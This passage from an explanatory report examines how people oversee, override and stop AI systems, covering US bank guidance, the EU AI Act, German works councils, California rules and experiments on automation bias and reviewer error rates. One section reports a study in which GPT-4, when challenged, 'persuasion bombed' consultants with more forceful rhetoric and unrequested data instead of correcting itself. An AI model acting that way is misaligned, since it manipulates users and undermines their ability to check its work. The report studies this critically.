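The best argument for the lighter version is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose ten reviewers, each working 220 days a year, are responsible for 400 models. If they divide their time equally, each model gets five and a half days. If 300 of the models have little effect on the bank and need only a day each, the reviewers can spend 19 days on each of the other 100. According to Orrick, industry feedback and recent OCC comments indicated that people had applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended, especially at small banks. SR 26-2 encourages banks to concentrate on models that affect large portfolios or serve important purposes, such as managing financial risk.

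SR 11-7 already allowed some of this. It called for effort to match a model's importance, and an annual review could simply confirm earlier work. Better training for examiners might therefore have solved part of the problem without new guidance. It is also hard to decide which models matter, because their importance can change quickly. The London portfolio tripled in three months. A bank that rates a model low-risk needs to set a size at which it will reassess it, and SR 26-2 suggests monitoring for such changes.

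The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* reports that the American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance as making room for responsible innovation. The piece accepts that SR 11-7 suited language models badly and that applying it rigidly was slowing their use, but criticises the agencies for removing one framework for these systems without providing another. It singles out AI agents that pass work to one another as a particular concern, because an early mistake can affect every later step while nobody is responsible for the whole chain.

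This criticism goes a little too far, because the agencies did not exempt such systems from all control. But they let each bank decide what the controls should be, so the people who want to use an AI system may also have the most say over who can stop it.

### A bank's own language-model assistant

Suppose the same bank gives its loan officers an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about lending policy. SR 26-2 does not cover the assistant, because the agencies consider generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving". They write in a footnote that a bank's existing risk management and governance practices should guide how it controls tools outside the guidance. The bank's own policies therefore determine who can correct, restrict or stop the assistant, subject to applicable laws and the general requirement to operate safely. If those policies do not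 mention the assistant, loan officers may not know whom to ask to correct or stop it.

Other kinds of AI remain covered if they meet the definition of a model, so a bank still has to consider SR 26-2 when it uses machine learning to predict defaults. The definition excludes simple arithmetic and most software that follows fixed rules, so hand-written rules like XCON's would probably fall outside it. Running in spreadsheets would not have exempted JPMorgan's VaR calculation, because it relied on statistical theory.

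The bank can voluntarily apply the older controls to its assistant. It could list the assistant in its inventory, state that the assistant is for answering policy questions and not for approving loans, and name someone in risk control who can restrict it. Validation would need more adaptation. The default model produces numbers the reviewer can compare with later defaults, but someone who knows the lending policy has to read the assistant's answers and judge whether they are right. The reviewer could ask the policy's knowledge owner to write 200 questions with agreed answers, including some about recently changed rules.

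The assistant may also change every week as staff add and remove documents. A full validation each time would be impractical, but if the bank never repeats the test, its approval will soon apply to a system that no longer exists. The bank could rerun the 200 questions automatically after each update and have an expert read only the answers that changed. It could require a full review whenever it replaces the language model or gives the assistant a new task. If the vendor can replace the model without warning, the bank should try to negotiate a contract that requires notice.

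Suppose the assistant also reads loan applications and rates each business's management from one to five, and the default model uses this rating. SR 26-2 still doesn't cover the assistant, but it does cover the default model, and the bank has to assess the quality of that model's inputs. The reviewer could therefore ask for evidence that the ratings are sound and, if nobody can provide any, recommend that the default model stop using them. If the assistant only answers questions, she has only the authority over it that the bank has chosen to give her.

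The agencies may yet fill this gap. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, said the agencies planned to ask for information "in the near future" about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. A request for information collects views but does not impose duties, so a bank already using an assistant has to decide for itself who can switch it off.

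## The EU AI Act: a legal duty to give overseers the power to override and stop

The EU AI Act requires that people have the power to override and stop "high-risk" AI systems, whereas American bank supervisors left each bank to decide who can switch off its AI assistant. The high-risk category includes many tools for managing staff, but usually not an assistant that answers questions about company policy. Article 14 of the Act covers how developers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it, and Article 26 covers what the organisation using it must do. Neither article applies before 2 December 2027.

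Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and a deployer uses it. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use", according to the definitions in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act. A company that builds a high-risk tool from its own staff's knowledge and then uses it is therefore both provider and deployer, with both sets of duties.

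### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes an AI system that allocates client work in a law firm based on a score for each associate (a lawyer who is not a partner). The score reflects hours billed, speed on past assignments, responsiveness to emails and participation in voluntary activities such as training. The Commission treats the system as high-risk because it affects associates' current working conditions and long-term careers.

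Suppose the firm makes its staffing manager the overseer. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's copy of the current text, lists five things the system must enable her to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

The overseer has to know the system's abilities and limits well enough to notice when it behaves oddly. If it counts billed hours but ignores leave, she should know that an associate who has just come back from four months' parental leave will get a misleadingly low score.

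The system must enable her to stay aware of **automation bias**, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provider could warn her in training, or design the screen so that she picks a lawyer before she sees the scores. The second would probably help more, but the Act does not prescribe either.

To interpret the output when one associate scores 62 and another 58, the overseer needs to be able to tell whether the difference means anything and what caused it. This ability gives her part of the power to question the system. But if the explanation on her screen makes no sense, Article 14 does not specify who at the firm has to give her a better one.

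In any particular situation, she can decide not to use the system, or to ignore, override or reverse its output. She can give a case to the associate with 58, or take back an assignment the system has already made.

She needs to be able to **interrupt the system** with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". If it stopped after removing a lawyer from a case but before naming a replacement, the client could miss a court deadline. A safer design would name the replacement before stopping, or put the case on a list for her to assign by hand.

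The list does not include the power to correct. If the staffing manager finds that the system marks down everyone who works part-time, she can override its choices or stop it, but Article 14 gives her no right to have the scoring changed. Nor does it let her restrict the system, for example by barring one department from using the scores while the others continue. The firm has its own duties as provider, and it would be sensible to give her a say in how it meets them.

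One overseer is enough for most high-risk systems, but remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces) requires two. Both must be competent and have the necessary training and authority, and they must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control.

### What the employer must do

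The powers in Article 14 would achieve little if the firm gave them to a trainee who was afraid to use them. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The staffing manager needs to know how to staff a case and how this system works. She has little authority if a senior partner can reinstate the system's choice whenever she overrides it. The Act does not define support, but it could reasonably include enough time to review the allocations and an IT colleague who will act when she asks.

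Article 26 has no rule about an overseer's pay or independence, both of which American bank supervisors addressed in 2011, so the firm could appoint someone whose bonus depends on the hours that associates bill. Neither article protects the overseer from punishment for an override, as the nurses' bill that California's governor vetoed would have done for nurses.

The firm must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the instructions limit the system to full-time lawyers, the firm cannot use its scores for part-timers. This restriction is useful when the firm buys the tool, but a firm that built its own tool wrote the instructions itself and may have made them very broad.

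A deployer that controls the system's input data must ensure that it is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. Suppose the law firm moves from hourly billing to fixed fees. Associates who work quickly will record fewer hours, so a score that rewards long hours will rank some of the best lawyers lowest. This is a form of dataset shift, and the rule gives the staffing manager a good legal argument for changing the inputs.

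The strongest duty in Article 26 is to suspend a system. The deployer must monitor the system, and if it has reason to consider that the system may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must stop using it and, without undue delay, inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority. The deployer does not need proof of harm. If a firm's staffing manager finds that women returning from maternity leave have received hardly any client work since the system arrived, that should be enough for the firm to suspend the system while it investigates, rather than just override a few allocations.

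If the firm establishes that the system has led it to break laws protecting fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination, it must report this immediately as a serious incident. It must also keep any automatic logs from the system that it controls for at least six months. That may be too short to investigate a pattern among people returning from leave, so the firm would do better to keep them longer.

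All these duties fall on the organisation, but Article 26 does not specify who inside it decides on a suspension, and it does not require a fallback procedure. A firm could appoint a capable overseer and still take weeks to suspend the system because nobody knew whether the decision was the overseer's, the managing partner's or the legal department's to make. For banks, the Act treats the monitoring duty as fulfilled if they comply with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law.

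Before using a high-risk system at work, an employer must inform the affected workers and their representatives. The Act does not require their consent.

### Which internal tools count as high-risk

Whether a stand-alone system is covered depends on Annex III of the Act, which lists particular uses in eight areas. In employment, it covers systems used to hire, promote or dismiss people, make other decisions about the terms of their work, monitor or evaluate them, or allocate tasks based on their behaviour or traits. A system that gives the next customer call to whoever is free would probably not be covered. Lawmakers included employment systems because they may affect careers, livelihoods and workers' rights, according to *Recital 57*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

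An employer cannot avoid the high-risk category by having someone approve each decision. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification depends on a system's intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. The law firm's system therefore stays high-risk even if a partner reviews every allocation. The guidelines are a consultation draft, so the final wording may differ.

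Systems on the list are exempt if they do not pose a significant risk. The exemption can apply to narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work, improvements to something a person has already finished, or checks for patterns in past human decisions. One of the Commission's examples is a writing assistant that tidies up managers' promotion reports after the managers have made their recommendations and assigned the ratings. A system that profiles people never qualifies, so a tool that scores associates on their behaviour cannot be exempt.

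Suppose the same law firm has an assistant that uses retrieval-augmented generation to answer questions about annual leave, expenses and court filing procedures. The Commission's examples suggest that it is not high-risk. They exclude a travel-planning tool from the category, and also an onboarding assistant that explains company policies, provided that the assistant does not monitor workers, feed into performance evaluations or affect the terms of their work. The firm's assistant may still quote an out-of-date filing deadline, which could lose a client's case, but Articles 14 and 26 do not require the firm to give anyone the power to stop it. The AI tool that relied on Amazon's outdated wiki would probably fall outside the employment category too, since it advised engineers rather than rating them.

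A tool can also be high-risk in some cases only because of whom it assesses. A European version of the bank model that estimated whether small businesses would repay their loans could assess both companies and sole traders. Under the draft guidelines, assessing a company's creditworthiness is not high-risk. But a sole trader is a natural person, so the model would probably be high-risk if it used loan officers' ratings of sole traders as individuals. Using it for companies as well would not change that.

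### When the document assistant starts to rate lawyers

The law firm's assistant keeps a log of who asked what. The head of litigation, choosing associates for a large case, asks it which of them seem weakest on court procedure. It searches the log and lists five people who have asked a lot of basic questions. She leaves all five off the case, including one who had been asking on behalf of a group of trainees.

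The head of litigation has now used the assistant to evaluate staff and allocate work according to their behaviour. Asking it a single question of this kind might count as misuse of a tool intended for something else. But if the firm knows about this use and lets it continue, or tells other department heads to do the same, it will be hard to argue that evaluating associates is not one of the tool's purposes.

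Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) explains that an organisation can become the provider of a high-risk system by using a general-purpose tool for a high-risk purpose, even if it did none of the original development. This applies to internal tools as well as purchased ones. Once the rules take effect, the organisation would have to assess and reduce the risks, prepare detailed technical documentation, declare that the system conforms to the Act and register it in an EU database, all before using it for the high-risk purpose. An organisation would find much of this difficult for an assistant it bought to answer questions about expenses.

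The firm could instead connect the two tools, so that the assistant's summary of each associate's questions fed into the allocation score. The Commission's draft treats linked systems, including AI agents that work together, as one system when their joint output materially influences a decision about a person. The firm could not avoid this by calling the assistant a separate product.

An IT administrator would notice nothing unusual, so the firm needs somebody who knows how managers are using the assistant and can restrict that use. That person could state in the tool's written purpose that nobody may use it to assess staff, then remove names from the log and stop managers from opening it. The last two measures are more reliable because they don't depend on a busy head of litigation remembering the policy.

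### The postponed dates and what applies now

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to the systems in Annex III from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published on 24 July and entered into force three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The table lists the new dates and the duties that already affect employers.

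| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Duty to support staff's AI literacy; ban on inferring workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act's transparency rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 14 and 26 for the uses in Annex III, including employment |
| 2 August 2028 | Articles 14 and 26 for AI in regulated products, such as some surgical robots |

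Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A provider that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the matching parts of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. A company designing a stop button today therefore has the text of Article 14 to follow, but no official standard.

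The Omnibus did not change the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. The Commission's copy of the Act labels new and amended passages, and there are none in Article 14. In Osborne Clarke's version, Article 26 reads the same as before. But the Omnibus did weaken the literacy duty. Organisations previously had to do their best to ensure that staff understood AI sufficiently. They now have to take measures to support that understanding, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Until December 2027, an overseer who wants training on a system can rely only on this weaker duty.

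Luxembourg's industry federation, FEDIL, reminds employers in its *AI Act update* that the transparency rules apply despite the postponement. A company that builds its own chat assistant, for instance, generally has to make clear to staff that they are dealing with an AI system.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, is also in force. It gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and that significantly affect them. Where a contract or consent permits such a decision, they can ask for a person to intervene. This could help an employee whom a system dismissed automatically, but it does little for an overseer who wants to switch the system off for everyone.

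### German works councils

The AI Act allows EU countries to give workers stronger rights through national laws or collective agreements. In Germany, some of those rights belong to works councils, which employees elect to represent them at their workplace. A council can sometimes prevent an employer from introducing a system, although its members don't have a stop button for it.

A German works council's power over an AI system depends on what the system does. Under section 90 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer that plans to use AI in its working methods must inform the council in good time and consult it. The council can object, but the employer may still go ahead. Under section 87, the employer needs the council's consent for technical equipment designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts interpret "designed" broadly, so equipment that can monitor employees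 usually counts, even if the employer doesn't plan to use it that way.

If the law firm were in Germany, it would need its works council's agreement for the allocation system. It would probably also need agreement for the document assistant, even though that tool is not high-risk under the AI Act, because the log records who asked what. If the two sides could not agree, they could go to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. The committee's decision would replace their agreement and could go against the council, so the council does not have an absolute veto.

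If the firm switched a system on without agreement or a committee decision, the council could ask a labour court to order the firm to stop. But in January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts. The employer could not see what they did in those accounts, so it could not use the tool to monitor them.

The right of consent covers monitoring and does not let a council halt a system because its knowledge is out of date. If the assistant kept no record of its users, section 87 might not apply, however bad the answers were. The council can bargain for more, for example by agreeing to the log only if the firm appoints a knowledge owner and agrees to suspend the assistant after a set number of confirmed errors. It can also bring in an expert to help assess an AI system, which matters because council members may know no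 more about the scoring than the associates do. But a workplace has a council only if its employees elect one, so many workers are not represented by one.

### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making in 2025. The rules took effect on 1 January 2026 and gave businesses already using the technology for significant decisions until 1 January 2027 to comply. These decisions include hiring, work allocation, pay, promotion and dismissal. Businesses must tell people about the technology before using it, explain its use on request and, in some cases, let people opt out.

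The rules apply when a business uses a system's output to make such a decision without human involvement. For a reviewer to count as involved, she has to meet three requirements:

- She knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision.
- She reviews and analyses the output, together with any other information relevant to the decision.
- She has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

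If a partner in a California law firm approves 40 allocations in ten minutes without opening any associate's file, he fails the second requirement, whatever his authority. If a junior administrator studies every file but has to accept the score, she fails the third. In both cases the rules would apply to the firm.

If a partner met all three requirements, the allocation system would fall outside California's rules but remain high-risk under the AI Act. California's approach gives employers a reason to grant reviewers real authority, because doing so spares them other duties, but also a reason to exaggerate how carefully those reviewers work. European employers have less reason to exaggerate when classifying a system, because having a human reviewer does not normally change its category.

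California's test also concerns only individual decisions. A partner could change any allocation and still have no power to switch the system off.

### Whether a legal duty makes oversight work

Complaints from Michigan's nurses led to the shutdown of the sepsis alerts, which is some evidence that human oversight works. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, therefore goes too far in claiming that there is none. But the hospital already had a committee that listened, and a law cannot easily create such a committee.

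Compliance is also hard to establish. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that there is no clear standard for "effective" oversight, or for how well an overseer must understand a system's limits. An inspector can check that the law firm appointed a staffing manager, sent her on a course and gave her a stop button, but these checks don't show whether she would notice a bad score.

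Bauer (2026) argues in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that overseers' ability to override a system cannot be seen in its output and declines when the system works well, presumably because they get little practice at finding mistakes. Regulators can see only the procedure, which he considers a poor substitute. He proposes that the provider promise to pay the client if the human backup fails. A provider that knew its overseers were ineffective would find such a promise expensive.

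The payment might have to be larger than the loss. If a client loses €100,000 and can prove the provider's failure only half the time, the provider has to promise €200,000 to cover the loss on average. Some courts would reduce that to €100,000 because they do not enforce contract terms they regard as penalties. Bauer knows of no court that has accepted maintaining human backup as a reason to allow more. His argument is a mathematical model with assumed values, and he runs a compliance consultancy. The idea also does not help an employer that builds its own tool, since it would be promising to pay its own staffing department.

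Inspectors can do more than read training certificates, however. They could ask the staffing manager to stop the system while they watch, and check what happens to the cases waiting for a lawyer. They could read the logs to see how often she overrides the system and whether partners reverse her decisions. If she has never overridden it in 5,000 allocations, they could insert a few obviously wrong scores and see whether she catches them. The Commission already looks beyond formal arrangements in one of its employment examples, a ride-hailing company whose AI system sets drivers' pay. People officially oversee the system, but the Commission notes that in practice the algorithm determines the outcome and appeals rarely change it.

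Gaube and colleagues suggest judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding forms of oversight: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it so well that the person and system do better together than either would alone. The law firm could decide which of these it expects from the staffing manager and measure that. If it only needs her to take over during a breakdown, a practice run twice a year may be enough. Catching unfair scores requires much more of her time. Article 14 also treats oversight as one safeguard among several, particularly for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, so the firm cannot rely on her to find every fault in the scoring.

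A different objection is that the Act regulates AI at work much like a product. Zahra Yusifli, a doctoral researcher, argues that this does not adequately address the unequal power between employers and workers. A machine operator and her manager usually both want the emergency stop to work. But if the allocation system raises the firm's profits by giving the most work to people who answer emails at midnight, the partners may not want the staffing manager to stop it. She works for them, and the Act lets them choose who has her job. Yusifli calls for additional sector-specific rules. A works council would also help, because the partners do not appoint its members.

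The legal duty still improves the staffing manager's position. Without it, she has to persuade the partners that stopping a profitable system is a good idea. From December 2027, she can tell them that the firm will be breaking the law if it keeps using a system that it has reason to think may be discriminating.

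## Experiments on whether people question and override AI systems

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will give the law firm's staffing manager the power to override a score, but she still has to recognise a bad one. Researchers study whether people rely too much on a tool (automation bias) or ignore it after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is right more often than they are (algorithm aversion).

### Child-welfare screeners and miscalculated scores

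Some of the best evidence in favour of human overseers comes from a software fault. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave staff on its child-welfare hotline a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20 for the risk to the children. Staff used the score, the call and the county's records to decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. If the tool predicted a high enough risk that a child would have to be taken from home, it labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

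Faulty database queries then fed the tool zeros in place of some facts about the families, which made some scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores staff saw on 11,802 calls with the scores they should have seen.

Staff investigated 66% of all the calls labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were better at noticing when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, because after investigating, social workers accepted more than half of the underestimated cases for services, compared with 15% of the others in that band.

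The tool did influence staff, so these results cannot be explained by staff ignoring it altogether. Before the county introduced the tool, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71% of such calls, although the overall share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%.

The study is limited because most of the errors in the scores were small and the "correct" score was itself only a prediction. Staff still investigated more than half of the families that the tool had wrongly labelled, though some of those calls may have deserved a visit for other reasons. De-Arteaga and colleagues also worked from past records, so they could not test why staff did well. They think it helped that staff could see the correct facts in the county's records while the tool was using zeros, and that staff had learned the job before there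 were any scores. People hired later, who have always had a score, might do worse.

Staff made many sound decisions about individual families, but their overrides did not correct the fault, and the queries kept returning zeros. The tool displayed a score without the facts used to calculate it, and De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have discovered the problem if they had seen those facts.

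### Doctors who follow wrong advice

Experiments with doctors are less encouraging. Researchers at a Beijing teaching hospital asked 40 clinicians to decide whether a ligament was torn in each of 200 knee scans. Each clinician read all the scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without, in random order. The system also displayed a confidence level, and the researchers warned the clinicians not to rely on the system when that level was low.

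With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, and the group made 290 mistakes, compared with about 1,000 without it. But in 132 of the 290, a clinician who had been right without the AI gave a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong diagnosis. These 132 cases are the basis for the study's main figure, that automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the mistakes made with AI.

The study's detailed results give a better estimate than this figure of the chance that a clinician will follow bad advice. In about 560 readings, the AI was wrong and the clinician had been right without it. Clinicians changed to a wrong answer in 132 of these, or nearly a quarter. When the AI was right, clinicians who had been right without it changed to a wrong answer in fewer than one in 200 readings, so ordinary inconsistency explains very few of the 132 changes.

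The AI misled even specialists: the nine sports medicine experts made only 33 mistakes in total when using it, but it had misled them in 14 of these. It misled clinicians of all kinds most often when it showed a confidence of just 25%, despite the warning. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians afterwards, and all of them denied being misled. An organisation therefore can't find out how much its staff defer to a system by asking them.

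An experiment on breast scans found a much larger effect. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate how suspicious each looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had chosen them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists gave the right rating.

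| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists resisted bad suggestions best, but still gave the wrong rating more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The setting was artificial, since users would probably lose trust quickly in a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. The comparison also mixes two effects, because a radiologist who sees a wrong suggestion may be misled by it and also lacks the help that a right one would have given her.

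The same problem affects a 2025 trial of language-model advice, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Its 44 participants were doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

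Doctors who received the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases with good advice, the gap on the other three was about 23 points. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, which was optional. The trial had no group that worked without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors with partly faulty advice do worse than doctors with none. It does show that a 20-hour course was not enough to protect doctors from faulty advice.

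### Recruiters and bankers who oversee a biased system

When a system discriminates, an overseer may have to notice a pattern across many decisions and then decide that fairness matters more than the system's advice, whereas a wrong diagnosis can be compared with a right answer. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes a test of this kind of oversight by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany.

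Each professional looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or played a game about repaying money, and the professionals earned more if they chose people who had done well. A third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" one that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told both AI groups which kind of system they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

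The warning made no measurable difference. The professionals followed the generic system, which was discriminatory, as often as the fair one. They had tended to favour women when deciding without AI. That preference disappeared with the fair system, and they discriminated against women with the generic one.

It would be natural to call this automation bias, but Gaudeul and colleagues call it algorithm aversion, because the professionals rejected so much of the advice. Even when one applicant's grade was two points higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The EU Policy Lab (2024), part of the Commission, wrote that overseers had "largely ignored AI advice". Both findings can be true. Suppose that recruiters choosing between a man and a woman pick the woman 52 times in 100 without AI, and that a biased system changes their minds in just five of those cases. They have ignored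 most of its advice, but they now pick the woman 47 times, and the group's preference has reversed. (These numbers are invented.)

The professionals also overrode the fair system to favour applicants who matched their own preferences. If an employer gives people more power to override, its decisions will therefore reflect some of their prejudices as well as their good judgement.

Money may explain some of the deference, because most participants would have earned more by following either system every time. Rejecting a discriminatory grade could leave them worse off, as it might at work. In later interviews and workshops, thirteen participants described their role as representing their employer and showed no wish to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override and for feedback on how their decisions had turned out. Recruiters have little chance to improve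 if they never learn how the applicants they rejected would have done.

People deferred more to AI in another hiring experiment, which HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes. Researchers at the University of Washington asked participants to pick three of five candidates for interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased suggestions. The participants' choices reflected the bias they were shown. The suggestions were simulated, so the researchers could control how biased they were.

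### Asking a language model to defend its answer

A study of management consultants suggests that asking a language model for its reasons is a poor way to check its work. An overseer who doubts an output can question the model before deciding whether to override the output, and the model will always produce an answer.

Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues studied Boston Consulting Group employees as they used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers logged 4,339 prompts from 72 consultants, many of whom asked the model to clarify or justify its suggestions, and categorised the persuasive techniques in its replies. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be a subset of a larger study.

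When consultants challenged an analysis, the model usually produced a more forceful case for the same conclusion instead of a correction, with appeals to logic, credibility and emotion. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing". MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the replies could include large amounts of unrequested data and analysis, which could overwhelm consultants and lead them to give up their own expert judgement.

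The study tested one model, released in 2023, on one task, and newer models may respond differently. A model that changed its answer whenever somebody objected would be no better, since it would also abandon correct answers. In either case, the model's reply to an objection is a poor guide to whether its first answer was right.

This affects people's power to question an AI system. Suppose the sales manager in the expenses example had asked the assistant whether it was sure about the £180 hotel limit. It could have replied with a confident paragraph about the travel policy, hotel costs in large cities and the importance of staying within limits. All of it would have been based on the same lapsed document, so she would have had no new evidence.

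Explanations built into a system can have a similar effect. In 2024 the Radiological Society of North America reported on an experiment in which doctors received AI advice with one of two kinds of explanation. "Local" explanations pointed to the part of the image behind the diagnosis, while "global" ones compared the image with other cases. When the advice was right, doctors' accuracy was 92.8% with local explanations and 85.3% with global ones. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with local explanations and 26.1% with global ones. Local explanations led doctors to trust the advice more quickly, whether or not it was correct.

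Practice may not solve the problem either. In an experiment described by researchers in The Parliament Magazine, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after they were told how the algorithm worked and had used it for several rounds.

### Whether people can still do the work without AI

Overseers also need to keep the skill that lets them notice mistakes, and staff need it for the fallback procedure. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland is the best-known evidence that regular use of AI might weaken this skill. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

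Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021 but continued to do some examinations without it. They compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after.

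The result is consistent with doctors having come to rely on the software to direct their attention. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so something else that changed over the winter, such as the mix of patients or how busy the doctors were, could account for some or all of the fall. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but could adjust only for what the centres had recorded. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over many years. The doctors may instead have been paying less attention on days without the software, which a reminder might fix.

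The study therefore cannot settle whether AI causes lasting loss of skill, but it gives employers a reason to measure how well staff work without a system while the system is still available. Otherwise, a hospital might discover that its staff have lost skills only when the system fails and it has to rely on them.

### How many errors reviewers leave behind

Many organisations have people check AI answers for errors. Suppose an internal assistant gives 1,000 answers a day and 2% of them, or 20, are wrong. If reviewers check every answer and catch half the errors, 10 wrong answers still reach staff every day, or 2,500 in a year of 250 working days.

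The number of errors that remain is:

remaining errors = answers × error rate × (1 − share checked × catch rate)

The catch rate is the share of errors that reviewers notice among the answers they check. The table assumes they choose answers at random and spend three minutes on each.

| Share of answers checked | Errors left if reviewers catch 25% | If they catch 50% | If they catch 80% | Reviewers' time per day |
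|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 15 | 10 | 4 | 50 hours |
| Half | 17.5 | 15 | 12 | 25 hours |
| One in ten | 19.5 | 19 | 18.4 | 5 hours |

Checking one answer in ten removes hardly any errors, however careful the reviewers are. Checking everything takes about seven people working full-time. A manager could cut this to about four hours by allowing 15 seconds per answer, roughly what the experts had in Faas and colleagues' marking exercise, but reviewers would almost certainly catch fewer errors. Amazon would have faced the same choice between saving senior engineers' time and letting them review carefully under the approval rule that the press attributed to it.

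A second reviewer with the same training as the first is likely to miss the same plausible errors, so close to ten would remain. If she also caught half, and her mistakes were unrelated to the first reviewer's, five would remain.

Reviewers also reject correct answers. If they catch half of the system's errors, they remove ten a day, but if they also replace 2% of the 980 correct daily answers with worse ones, they add about 20. At that catch rate, they do more harm than good once they spoil more than about 1% of the correct answers. Reviewers can spoil correct answers by following their own preferences, as the recruiters who overrode the fair system did.

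Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as a system improves. Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people have less reason to make an effort when an AI is usually right, so they can make worse decisions with a better system. He tested this with 181 professional recruiters who reviewed nearly 8,000 CVs. Those with the more accurate AI assessed applications less accurately than those with a weaker one. If a system produces 1,000 outputs a day and its error rate halves from 2% to 1%, but reviewers go from catching 50% of errors to catching 20%, eight errors remain each day instead of ten. Five would remain if reviewers still caught 50%.

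Organisations can get much more from the same review hours by choosing which answers to check. Suppose 12 of the 20 daily errors are among 100 answers about recently changed policies. Reviewers who check only those 100 and catch 80% of the errors remove nearly ten, about as many as they removed by checking all 1,000 and catching 50%. This requires someone who knows where the system tends to go wrong.

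Random checks are still useful for finding unexpected errors. If a single outdated document causes eight of the 20 daily errors, a reviewer who samples 100 answers a day and catches half of the errors in them should find one of those eight every two or three days. Correcting only that answer achieves very little, but if she can get the document removed, the number of errors falls permanently from 20 a day to 12.

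### Green's argument that oversight protects faulty systems

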